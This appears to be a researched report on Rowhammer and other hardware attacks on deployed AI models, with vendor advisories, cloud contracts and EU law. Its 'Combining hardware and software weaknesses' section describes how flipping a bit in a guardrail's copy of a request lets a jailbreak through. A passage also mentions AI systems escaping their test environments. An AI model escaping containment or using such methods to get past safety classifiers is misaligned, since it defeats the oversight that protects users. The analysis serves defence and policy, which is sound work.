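As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a hardware attack on an AI model in real use. Most attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Hardware attacks are most plausible where those easier ways are blocked, especially on locked devices and on GPUs that strangers share.

### After the research came out

The Toronto team told NVIDIA about GPUThor, the Rowhammer attack that gets past ECC, in April 2026. It later told Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and planned to release its code on 15 November, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026). No news report up to early December confirms the release or describes an attack that used the code, but three weeks after the planned date is early for such reports to appear.

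The code for GPUHammer, which Lin and colleagues published in 2025, has been available for longer. Hu and colleagues got it working on their own card, so published code helps others repeat an attack. Nobody has reported a criminal using it, but that may be because it produced too few bit flips to be worth the trouble.

Press reports disagree about what GPUThor can do. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access on all four workstation cards with ECC on, but the researchers tested ECC only on their own A6000. The security company Kaspersky (2026), in *GPUThor: another server attack attempt through the GPU*, calls this kind of attack "largely theoretical" and says the researchers could not demonstrate running code of their choice. That understates the result, because they gained root access on the A6000.

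The attacker has to run a program on the GPU, but doesn't have to be a customer. The Next Web points out that the program could be a downloaded software package or an AI agent that is allowed to run code. It cites two cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI systems escaped from their test environments. Neither escape used a hardware flaw, which suggests that escaping through software is still easier.

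### Easier ways to do the same thing

Someone who can download a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and someone who controls the host can replace the model file. Attackers without that control can look for software flaws. In September 2026, *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day* (Paganini, 2026) reported that someone had published a demonstration exploit for an NVIDIA flaw that had no fix yet.

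| Aim | Easier method | When a hardware attack may be worth the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a model's safeguards | Retrain an open model, or try many prompts | The model runs on a locked device or controls something physical |
| Make another user's model give bad answers | Steal an administrator's password and replace the file | The attacker shares the GPU but has no other access |
| Copy secret weights | Steal the file, or train an imitation on the model's answers | The weights are readable only inside protected hardware |
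| Interrupt a service | Flood it with requests | The attacker shares the GPU and wants the crash to look like a fault |
| Sabotage many devices | Hide harmful code in an update | The attacker helps to design or make the chips |

Attackers may also choose a hardware attack to avoid leaving traces, because reloading the model removes the corrupted weights and much of the evidence. But hammering raises the GPU's error counts, and an attacker with a coil has to get close to the device.

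Attackers have a stronger motive to target a model with closed weights, but most attacks on it are harder because the attacker can't study a copy in advance. Forging an attestation to obtain the decryption key is a more realistic way to steal the weights than measuring a chip's emissions.

### Combining hardware and software weaknesses

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in systems built from several models and tools, a hardware attack may be more useful as one step in a larger attack. In the paper's example, one model rewrites the user's request, a second model called a guardrail judges whether the request is safe, and a third answers it. A prompt designed to trick the third model may never reach it intact.

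The attacker first uses a software flaw to crash the model that rewrites requests. Many systems skip this model if it fails. The attacker then flips a bit in the guardrail's copy of the request, changing a word such as "bomb" to something harmless. The answering model has its own copy, so it still receives the original request, with a jailbreak attached.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this with 50 harmful prompts. Changing one chosen word misled the guardrail in 82% of cases. Making it pay far too much attention to one random word worked in 94%. The jailbreaks succeeded for 41 of the 50 prompts, or 82%. The researchers then multiplied these rates by 97.3%, a probability of causing a bit flip that they took from an earlier Rowhammer study:

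0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 ≈ 0.75

The researchers calculated the 75% success rate without flipping any bits in hardware. The calculation assumes that the software attack always works and that the attacker can hit the guardrail's copy of a particular request while it is in memory. The copy may be there for only a moment, whereas GPUThor's fast attack on page tables took about a minute.

The attacker has easier options here too. In a separate test, the guardrail blocked only 63% of the harmful requests that the answering model failed to refuse, so an attacker could keep trying different prompts. Creating each jailbreak took an average of about two hours on four GPUs and required a model's weights. An attacker who has the answering model's weights could instead remove its safeguards on their own hardware. The full attack makes more sense if the system has private data or tools that the attacker wants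 to use, or if a jailbreak developed on an open model also works on a closed one.

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that software bugs can change the same data without Rowhammer. They also note that hardware attacks are harder when a system's parts run on different machines, because the attacker has to share a machine with the right part. Their second example, in which a tampered database makes an agent send private data to a malicious application, doesn't need a hardware fault. The experiments support the idea that a fault in one model can undo the protection of a whole system, but they don't show that attackers would choose Rowhammer to cause that fault.

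### How often hardware fails by accident

Accidental errors provide a baseline for judging suspicious ones. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyses error logs from 1,056 data-centre GPUs at the University of Illinois, covering 11.7 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour).

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 9.6 million | 2.1 million |
| Memory errors that ECC could not repair | 34 | 24 |
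| Errors with two bits flipped at once | 1 | 17 |
| Average time between unrepairable errors on one GPU | 283,271 hours (32 years) | 88,768 hours (10 years) |

The remaining errors in the second row were repeated single-bit errors at the same location, which NVIDIA's driver also treats as unrepairable. Cui and colleagues attribute the H100's higher rate mainly to its larger memory.

Both averages are far below GPUThor's rate of about one such error an hour on an A6000. The study did not cover the Illinois system's 400 A40 cards, which would allow a closer comparison because they use GDDR6 memory like the A6000.

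Silent errors don't appear in these logs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure works out at one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would have one about every 50 years, but a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have one every 35 hours.

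These figures include only the errors that the companies noticed. Meta (2025) writes that silent errors often come from defects in the silicon and can go unnoticed for long periods. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises Meta's findings, gives a rate of about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays. It doesn't give a time period, so the figure can't be converted into errors per hour. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that Google, ByteDance and DeepSeek have also drawn attention to silent errors.

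### Accident or attack?

Operators can infer little about the cause of a crash from the crash alone. Users of the Illinois system submitted 1.4 million jobs, and about 13% failed. Cui and colleagues linked only 3,359 of these failures to GPU errors. Nearly all of those involved an error in the GPU's memory management unit, and a bug in the user's own program can also cause such an error.

A burst of unrepairable memory errors is more suspicious, but a failing memory chip can cause one too. The host could test this by moving the customer's program to another card. If the errors follow the program, hammering is the more likely explanation. A host that just replaces a card flagged as defective may never learn the cause. The Illinois logs also omit individual errors that ECC repaired, so they provide no baseline for the error counts that hosts can watch for signs of hammering.

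Altered chips would be especially hard to recognise. *LLM-PRISM* explains that heavy AI workloads can expose defects in chips that passed their factory tests. A chip sabotaged to wear out early would show the same pattern. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* describes the error patterns of data-centre GPUs as underexplored, so investigators don't reliably know what accidental errors look like.

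Companies that train models can check for silent hardware errors by returning to a saved copy and repeating the calculation. If a strange result disappears, such an error was probably the cause, according to *Silent data corruption*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website. Deployers rarely do this when a model gives a wrong answer, because models also make mistakes on hardware that works properly.

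For this reason, the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. If victims recognised and reported only one attack in a hundred, there would be a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 attacks produced no reports. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against attacks with obvious effects, such as repeated crashes, because victims are likely to investigate those. When a model suddenly starts to fail, an accidental fault or a software bug is still a much more likely explanation than an attack, since both are known to be common.

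### The risk for each type of deployment

An outsider is unlikely to carry out a hardware attack on a model served through a hosted API. Customers send prompts but normally can't run their own programs on the GPU, and large services mostly use data-centre cards on which nobody has demonstrated a Rowhammer attack. The host's staff could do more, but they usually have easier ways to attack the model. Accidental silent errors are more common than attacks because the fleets are large.

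For open-weight models on rented GPUs, the risk depends mainly on whether strangers share the card. It is low for a customer who rents a whole data-centre GPU. A shared Ampere workstation card with ECC off is the most realistic target for a remote attack, because researchers have already ruined another user's model on one. With ECC on, the main risk is a crash.

When a model with closed weights runs on a customer's servers, theft is a more serious risk than corruption, since the customer has little reason to damage a model it pays for. Few customers would risk a lawsuit by stealing the weights, but the supplier might never learn that a copy exists.

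Physical attacks are most plausible on robots and other edge devices, particularly by owners who want to remove restrictions from a device they can't unlock any other way. Owners can keep trying in private. A stranger who wants to cause harm would usually find it easier to damage the device or interfere with its sensors. Attacks with a coil are unlikely to spread widely, because the attacker has to reach each device in person.

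## Who can prevent each attack, and what do hardware makers and clouds accept as their job?

For most of these attacks, the party best placed to prevent them has not promised to do so. Hosts can switch on error correction (ECC) and stop strangers from sharing a GPU, but only hardware makers can build memory that resists Rowhammer. So far, NVIDIA and AMD have responded to Rowhammer mainly with advice to customers. The large clouds accept responsibility for their hardware in general terms, and model suppliers disclaim almost all liability for what happens when others run their weights.

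### NVIDIA's advice in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's first notice on GPU Rowhammer, number 5671, is dated 9 July 2025, according to a press report reproduced in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. NVIDIA issued it in response to GPUHammer, the first such attack. It wrote that the Toronto researchers had succeeded on an A6000 with ECC off and had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as The Hacker News quotes it. Enabling ECC was the right advice for GPUHammer, which produced only single flips.

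NVIDIA's notice covered more than the one card the researchers had successfully attacked. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists workstation and data-centre products from seven families, including the Jetson boards used in robots. According to The Hacker News, NVIDIA wrote that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings", and it did not claim that all of the products were vulnerable.

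ECC is always on in newer cards that have it inside the memory chips. On older cards, somebody has to check the setting. TechSpot describes checking it through the central processor or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for running the server remotely. Someone who rents a virtual machine normally can't reach the management controller, and can check through the processor only if the host allows it. NVIDIA addressed its advice to customers, but on a rented machine the host decides whether they can follow it.

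The second notice, number 5873, followed on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. By then the Toronto team had shown NVIDIA that GPUThor could get past ECC. OSG (2026), a security bulletin from a consortium that pools computing power for research, lists NVIDIA's five recommendations:

- switch on ECC on every GPU that supports it;
- switch on the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a GPU can reach, and verify that it works;
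- use data-centre products where security matters more;
- monitor memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and replacements of faulty memory rows;
- review how customers share GPUs and how well their programs are kept apart.

The main change between 2025 and 2026 is that ECC went from being the remedy to being one of several layers of protection. OSG tells its members not to treat ECC by itself as complete protection, and adds that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

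A properly configured IOMMU blocks one of GPUThor's two routes to root access, but not the one that exploits bugs in NVIDIA's driver. According to OSG, NVIDIA advises that such an IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the demonstrated route from the GPU to the host, which is a little optimistic.

Some evidence supports the recommendation to use data-centre products. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA notes that the same attack patterns caused no bit flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e cards the researchers tested. However, A6000 owners would have to buy a different card to follow this recommendation.

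All five measures are tasks for owners and hosts, but NVIDIA could also make some changes. Lin and colleagues suggest in the GPUHammer paper that the driver could place data at different physical addresses each time a program runs, so that an attacker would have to map the memory again. They expect this to reduce speed somewhat. They also suggest memory managers that wait before reusing released memory, or reuse it in a random order, which would make it harder to get a victim's weights placed on a weak cell. Whoever sets up the serving software could choose such a manager, though it would use more memory.

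NVIDIA does accept one duty for memory that fails, which is to replace cards whose spare memory rows can no longer cover the faulty ones. Lin and colleagues point out that an owner could abuse this policy by hammering a card until it qualifies for a free replacement. Two of their four cards produced enough double flips to qualify. The policy doesn't cover the consequences of wrong answers from a model that ran on the card.

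### AMD's bulletin

AMD published a bulletin on GPUHammer, SB-7049, on 3 December 2025, almost five months after NVIDIA's first notice. GPUHammer had flipped bits only on an NVIDIA card, but AMD also sells cards with GDDR6 memory. AMD says that it supports ECC for this memory, and that ECC will detect the corruption and either repair or report it. That is a fair description for one or two flipped bits, but GPUThor later showed that it does not always hold for three. GPUThor tested only NVIDIA cards, and AMD has not revised its bulletin.

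The bulletin names twelve product families, from gaming cards to workstation cards, but does not specify which of them offer ECC or whether it is on by default. The list has at least one mistake, because the Radeon VII has HBM2 memory, not GDDR6. An owner would therefore have to look up the card's memory type and ECC support elsewhere.

AMD states at the foot of the page that it "assumes no liability of any kind" in connection with the bulletin or the use of the products it describes. It adds that every computer system has vulnerabilities that nobody can completely prevent. It refers buyers to their signed agreement with AMD or to its standard terms of sale. A large cloud company might therefore have negotiated better terms, but a customer who rents a GPU from that company is not a party to its agreement with AMD.

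### What happened after researchers reported the attacks

| Attack | Reported to NVIDIA | NVIDIA's response | Response from the clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | 11 November 2025 | Said it might update its 2025 notice | Google paid $600; the researchers mention no response from Amazon or Microsoft |
| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | Asked for an embargo until 25 August; published a new notice on 21 August | The researchers told Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and mention no response |
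| FATCAT | 9 October 2026 | Acknowledged the report on 19 October | Not applicable, since the attack needs physical access to a device |

The GPUThor researchers kept their findings secret for almost four months at NVIDIA's request, which gave the company time to prepare its advice. On GPUBreach, NVIDIA said only that it might update its guidance, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* and the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. BleepingComputer also reports the researchers' warning that owners of consumer GPUs without ECC have no protection against the attack.

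Google's $600 is the only payment on record. It is a small sum for an attack that gives an ordinary program control of the whole machine, but it shows that Google considered the report relevant to its own services. NVIDIA describes its programme for receiving such reports as "without bounties", so the lack of a payment is not evidence of how seriously it took the attack.

Amazon and Microsoft have not responded publicly. They may rent out few of the affected cards, or they may have changed settings without announcing it, and customers can't tell which.

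GPUThor also has no CVE number, according to OSG. A CVE number identifies one security flaw in a public catalogue. Many companies use these numbers to decide what to fix, and their scanning tools look for them, so a flaw without one is easy to miss. OSG describes Rowhammer as a general class of attack not specific to NVIDIA, which might explain why GPUThor has none. But Blacksmith, a Rowhammer attack on DDR4 main memory, received a number in 2021 (CVE-2021-42114).

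The disclosure of a different GPU flaw followed the usual process. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how one program could read data that another had left in a GPU's local memory. On one AMD card, about 181 MB leaked for each question to a language model, enough to reconstruct the answer with high precision. Trail of Bits worked on the flaw, CVE-2023-4969, with a public coordination centre and all the major GPU makers from September 2023 until it published the details in January 2024.

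Horvath and colleagues report that NVIDIA acknowledged FATCAT, but they record no promise of a fix. They want hardware makers to add ECC to small devices, which often lack it, though ordinary ECC would not repair every fault. They also suggest that whoever runs the serving program could add random delays between layers to make the pulse harder to time, and that model suppliers could train refusals that are spread across the whole model, so that losing one matrix would not remove most of them. Nobody has tested these proposals against the attack.

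### What the clouds accept

A cloud company's shared-responsibility statement divides security tasks between the company and its customers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is responsible for "security of the cloud", which includes the hardware and the buildings, and leaves "security in the cloud" to the customer. On a rented virtual machine, the customer manages the operating system, its updates and the applications. Microsoft is responsible for the physical servers, network and data centres whatever the customer rents. Google divides the tasks similarly, but under a principle it calls "shared fate" it also helps customers with secure default settings and guidance.

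The companies have extended these statements to AI. AWS's 2023 *Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts projects into five types, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch, and lists questions about governance, law, risk, controls and resilience for each. It is mainly a guide to what the customer should think about.

Microsoft's version comes closest to addressing hardware attacks. It divides an AI service into a platform, an application and the way people use it. The platform layer includes protecting the infrastructure that runs the model and the settings that change its behaviour, such as the weights. Microsoft does this for a finished product such as Copilot, but a customer who runs their own model on a rented machine takes on much more of it.

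All three companies therefore accept responsibility for the hardware, but none of these statements, in the versions published by 2025, mentions flipped bits, Rowhammer or ECC. The ECC setting doesn't clearly belong to either the cloud or the customer. It is a property of the hardware, which would make it the cloud's job, but somebody has to choose it, and NVIDIA's notices treat it as the customer's choice. A customer with full control of a rented GPU may be able to switch ECC on, but one who shares a card usually can't.

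Financial promises are narrower than statements about responsibility. AWS's standard agreement for virtual machines gives customers credits when a machine loses its outside connection for too long. A machine that stays connected while its model gives wrong answers counts as available. In its general customer agreement, AWS declines to guarantee that customers' content will not be lost or altered. A bit flipped in a model's weights would be such an alteration, though nobody seems to have tested this in a dispute.

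### Contracts and licences from model suppliers

A supplier that offers its model over the internet controls the serving program, and either owns the machines or chooses the company that does. It could check the weights in memory and require ECC in its contract with the host, but its customers can't do either.

In its 2023 business terms, OpenAI promised that its services would substantially match their documentation. A badly corrupted model might break that promise, but one that gives slightly worse answers would be hard to tell from a healthy model, since the documentation doesn't guarantee correct answers. The terms also limited OpenAI's liability, in most cases, to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Under that limit, a firm paying $2,000 a month could claim at most $24,000, however much the wrong answers had cost it. OpenAI's terms for individual users, which took effect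 in December 2024, go further and exclude any warranty that the service will be accurate or error-free.

Suppliers of open weights promise even less, as is normal for something they give away. Many use standard software licences, such as Apache 2.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and MIT for DeepSeek's R1. Both licences provide the work "as is", without any warranty. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models does the same, and makes users responsible for deciding whether the model suits their purpose.

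The Apache licence comes closest to mentioning hardware faults. It excludes liability for damages that arise from using the work, including "computer failure or malfunction". Such clauses are usually meant for software that damages a computer, but the wording is broad enough to also cover a Rowhammer attack, in which a hardware fault corrupts the software. The exclusion applies only as far as the law allows, and a company that redistributes the model may sell its own warranty. None of these licences mentions the integrity of the weights after loading.

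This division makes some sense because a supplier of open weights doesn't know who has downloaded them or what machine they run on, and can't inspect that machine. The supplier can sign the files, publish hashes for the converted formats and choose a design that tolerates faults better. The remaining protection depends on the deployer and the host.

### A rented card without an ECC switch

Suppose a firm wants to answer customers' questions with Qwen3-8B, an open model that takes up about 16 GB in 16-bit form. The firm rents an RTX A5000, a workstation card with 24 GB of memory, from a small cloud company. It downloads the weights and verifies their signature, then reads NVIDIA's notice and looks for the setting that turns on ECC.

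A rented card may not have the ECC setting. GPUThor reports that it was missing on the A5000 and two other rented cards. GPUBreach, by Lin and colleagues, also reports that two cloud companies offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The paper withholds the companies' names to protect their customers, so a firm choosing a provider can't use it to avoid them.

The providers have a commercial reason to leave ECC off, because it would reduce the A5000's usable memory from 24 GB to 22.5 GB and could slow the firm's model by up to 10%. The Next Web adds that giving each customer a separate card would raise prices further, because some providers make their money selling shared GPU time by the hour. No Rowhammer attack on such a card was known until 2025, so these providers had little to lose by leaving ECC off.

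The firm can do little about NVIDIA's other recommendations either. The host configures the IOMMU, and a customer inside a virtual machine can't reliably verify the setting. Without ECC, the GPU corrects no errors, so the firm can't watch for the warning signs that NVIDIA tells customers to monitor. The firm can ask how the provider separates its customers but has to take the answer on trust. It can follow the advice to use a data-centre product, but that means paying for a more expensive card.

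The customer can rent the whole card and avoid running code it doesn't trust. If it runs its own serving program, it can also periodically check the weights in memory, though this would not catch every attack.

Switching on ECC would not be enough to make a shared card safe. Lin and colleagues estimate that GPUThor would cause an error on an A5000 that ECC detects but can't repair about every 20 minutes, and each one would crash the card. With 18 minutes for each reset, the card would be out of service for almost half the time:

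18 ÷ (20 + 18) ≈ 47%

The estimate assumes that the attacker resumes hammering after every reset, but a provider would probably notice the crashes and remove the customer responsible. A crash is still better for the firm than a model that keeps running on corrupted weights. To prevent both crashes and corruption, the provider would have to stop unrelated customers from sharing the card.

If another customer corrupts the model, the firm will struggle to make anyone pay. Alibaba's licence excludes liability, and NVIDIA can point to its advice to enable ECC. The provider may owe credits for lost connections, but probably not for wrong answers unless the contract covers them. The firm would also have to show, without an error log, that a hardware fault caused the damage. Its best chance of protection is to ask for ECC, its own card and access to the error log before it signs.

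OSG shows how an organisation can deal with the problem when it doesn't own the machines. It asked the institutions that provide its computers to list their GPU models and memory types, and to start with shared systems, GDDR6 cards and machines where users can run any program. It told administrators to verify that ECC is on and that the IOMMU is actually restricting the GPU. These instructions give each task to someone with the access to do it, which NVIDIA's general advice to customers does not do. OSG also named two other GDDR6 models previously in its pool, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, but made clear that NVIDIA had not confirmed either as vulnerable.

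### Who can act and who has agreed to

| Deployment | Duty | Who has the means | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted API | Switch on ECC and the IOMMU | Host | Large clouds accept hardware security in general, without naming these settings |
| Hosted API | Check the weights in memory | Model supplier, if it runs the serving program | No specific promise in OpenAI's terms |
| Open weights on a rented GPU | Switch on ECC | Host; the deployer only if the host allows it | NVIDIA assigns it to customers; some hosts leave it off or offer no option |
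| Open weights on a rented GPU | Keep strangers off the same card | Host; the deployer can pay for a whole card | Large clouds accept the separation of customers in general; smaller hosts vary |
| Open weights on a rented GPU | Check the weights in memory | Deployer, if it runs the serving program | The deployer by default, because the licences leave the risk with the user |
| Closed weights on a customer's servers | Switch on ECC and the IOMMU | The customer, or the company that manages the machines | Whoever the individual contract names |
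| Closed weights on a customer's servers | Prevent physical tampering | The customer | The customer, if the contract requires it; Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their server protections |
| Robot or other edge device | Add shielding, pulse sensors and memory integrity checks | Hardware maker and device manufacturer | Nobody so far; NVIDIA has acknowledged the FATCAT report |
| Any GPU with vulnerable memory | Build memory that resists Rowhammer | Hardware maker, including the memory manufacturer | No commitment in AMD's bulletin or in NVIDIA's five recommendations |

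## What do laws and standards require of suppliers and deployers?

No EU or US law expressly requires anyone to check a model's weights while the model is running. But several EU laws are broad enough to cover a hardware attack, because they require products to withstand faults and tampering in general. Most of these duties fall on whoever sells the finished product, and many don't apply yet.

Three EU laws matter most. The AI Act sets rules for AI according to how much harm it could do. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. The Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people harmed by a defective product. Robots must also meet the EU's rules for machinery.

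| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act, Article 55: duties for suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duties to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions |
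| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

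A company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption would presumably continue even if researchers later found a weakness in the hardware, because the design would not have changed.

### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* quotes the full definition). A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that one organisation can be both.

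| Party | Usual role under the AI Act | When the role changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Provider of a general-purpose model | It also becomes the provider of an AI system if it sells a finished one, such as a chatbot |
| Deployer | Deployer, if it uses the system in its own work | It becomes a provider if it sells a system under its own name or turns an existing one to a high-risk use |
| Host | No role of its own | It may count as a supplier of services to a high-risk system |
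| Hardware maker | No role of its own | It may count as a supplier of components, or as a provider if it sells a finished AI system |

The EU AI Act has no role for hosts and hardware makers, which is a gap because they control the memory and the chip. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the Act's duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and also omits hosts and hardware makers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's roles suggest.

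### Article 15: faults and attacks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against both faults and attacks, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. A system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise within it or in its environment. It must also resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance.

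The first rule therefore covers bits that flip by accident, and the second covers bits that an attacker flips with Rowhammer. The provider may not be able to tell which has happened, but some defences help with both. The article suggests backups and fail-safe plans.

Article 15 lists AI-specific attacks that providers should guard against where appropriate, including poisoned training data, poisoned models and deceptive inputs. None of these involves hardware, but the list is not exhaustive. Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, providers should also consider the "underlying ICT infrastructure" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 15 is therefore better read as covering hardware attacks, but it doesn't specify how much protection is enough. The overdue technical standards are supposed to fill in such details.

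*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act turns some of its general principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 is one of these requirements, so it would normally not cover a firm that answers customers' questions with an open model on a rented GPU, even if another user of the GPU could corrupt the model.

### Articles 25 and 26: the supply chain and the user

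Article 25 determines when responsibility moves from one company to another. For example, a firm that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for choosing job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties in Article 15. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must then supply documents, technical access and information about "known limitations and failure modes". These could include a model's sensitivity to errors in its quantisation scales, if the original provider knows about it. The original provider can avoid the duty to supply this material by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

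The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must cover the information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A provider could use the agreement to require a host to turn on ECC and report memory errors.

Article 25 doesn't mention either of these measures. A host might argue that it rents out general-purpose computers and supplies nothing specific to the AI system. The wording favours the provider because it covers services that a high-risk system uses, but a chipmaker may have no direct contact with the provider. The Omnibus made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

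Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to take steps to follow the provider's instructions, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed is dangerous, they must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities.

For hardware attacks, the most important deployer duty in Article 26 of the EU AI Act is to follow the provider's instructions. If the provider writes that the system may run only on GPUs with ECC turned on, the deployer has to take appropriate steps to comply. If the instructions don't mention hardware, Article 26 gives the deployer no specific reason to check it. The deployer must also keep logs, but only those that the AI system generates and the deployer controls. A GPU's error counts may not qualify, especially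 if only the host can read them.

### Article 55: the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The Act presumes systemic risk if a model was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can enforce this requirement from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

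Article 55 is the closest the AI Act comes to making a model supplier responsible for the machines its model runs on. A supplier that rents GPUs from a cloud company still has this duty, so it needs to secure the hardware through its contract. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 has no separate requirement for resilience to accidental faults.

The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists the dangers lawmakers had in mind, including leaks, theft, unauthorised access and the "circumvention of safety measures". A bit flip that stops a model from refusing harmful requests would fit that last description.

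Suppliers may show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code is voluntary and is mainly meant to stop people from copying unreleased weights. For weights in use, it recommends confidential computing with attestation "as appropriate". It also calls for strict limits on who can enter data centres and regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices. These physical measures complement confidential computing, which a small device attached to the memory can defeat on current servers.

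The code offers less protection against corruption. One of its aims is to reduce the risk that insiders sabotage a model's training or use, but the only measure it lists for this is checking the training data for signs of tampering. A supplier could follow every measure in the code's security appendix and never check whether the weights in memory have changed.

### What makers of chips and devices must do

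The Cyber Resilience Act covers a broad range of hardware and software, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. GPUs, small computing boards and connected robots can fall within it. According to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, the Act can also cover remote computing that the manufacturer designs or is responsible for, if the product needs that computing to perform one of its functions. A robot maker that runs its robots' model in its own cloud service may therefore have to secure that service too.

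From 11 December 2027, new products must meet the security requirements in the Act's first annex. One that fits hardware attacks particularly well requires products to protect the data and programs they store or process from unauthorised changes, and to report corruption. Encrypted memory without an integrity check, as on the boards in the FATCAT study, would protect poorly against such changes and would not report corruption. However, the requirement applies only where the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows that it is relevant, and the manufacturer may conclude that attacks with a coil are too unlikely to matter.

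Products must also reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. This could affect GPUs that ship with ECC off. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could use effectively "under practical operational conditions", so a manufacturer could argue that a laboratory demonstration doesn't meet this test. That argument would be weak for GPUHammer, in which an ordinary user's program damaged another user's model, and stronger for an attack that relies on a single silent error on one card.

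A flaw that software can't fix still falls under the Act. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities without delay, "including by providing security updates", which leaves room for other remedies, such as changing a setting or replacing or recalling the product. They must also correct, withdraw or recall, as appropriate, any product that doesn't meet the requirements. The Act doesn't specify whether advice to switch on ECC would be enough for a card whose memory remains vulnerable to triple bit flips. The Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, according to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission publishes implementation guidance* (2026).

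The EU Cyber Resilience Act also limits the duty to handle vulnerabilities to a product's support period, normally at least five years. Workstation GPUs can stay in use for longer than that. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* instead describes the duty as lasting for a product's full operational life.

Manufacturers' reporting duties already apply, including for products sold before December 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Until then, only the first two deadlines apply. The Act also covers measures that only reduce the risk, so advice to turn on memory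 error correction (ECC) might start the 14 days even if it doesn't repair the memory.

A flaw counts as actively exploited only if someone has used it in a real attack, as TechTarget explains. GPUThor and FATCAT were laboratory work, so neither would have triggered the reporting duty. The duty applies only to manufacturers, so a cloud company that noticed an attack on rented GPUs would not have to report it under this Act, though it might under NIS2, a separate EU law on the security of important services.

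The Omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and has the right declaration. The manufacturer's risk assessment should therefore cover attempts by outsiders to alter the AI's behaviour, according to the European Commission's *Recital 77* page. Article 15's separate requirement for resilience to accidental faults still applies.

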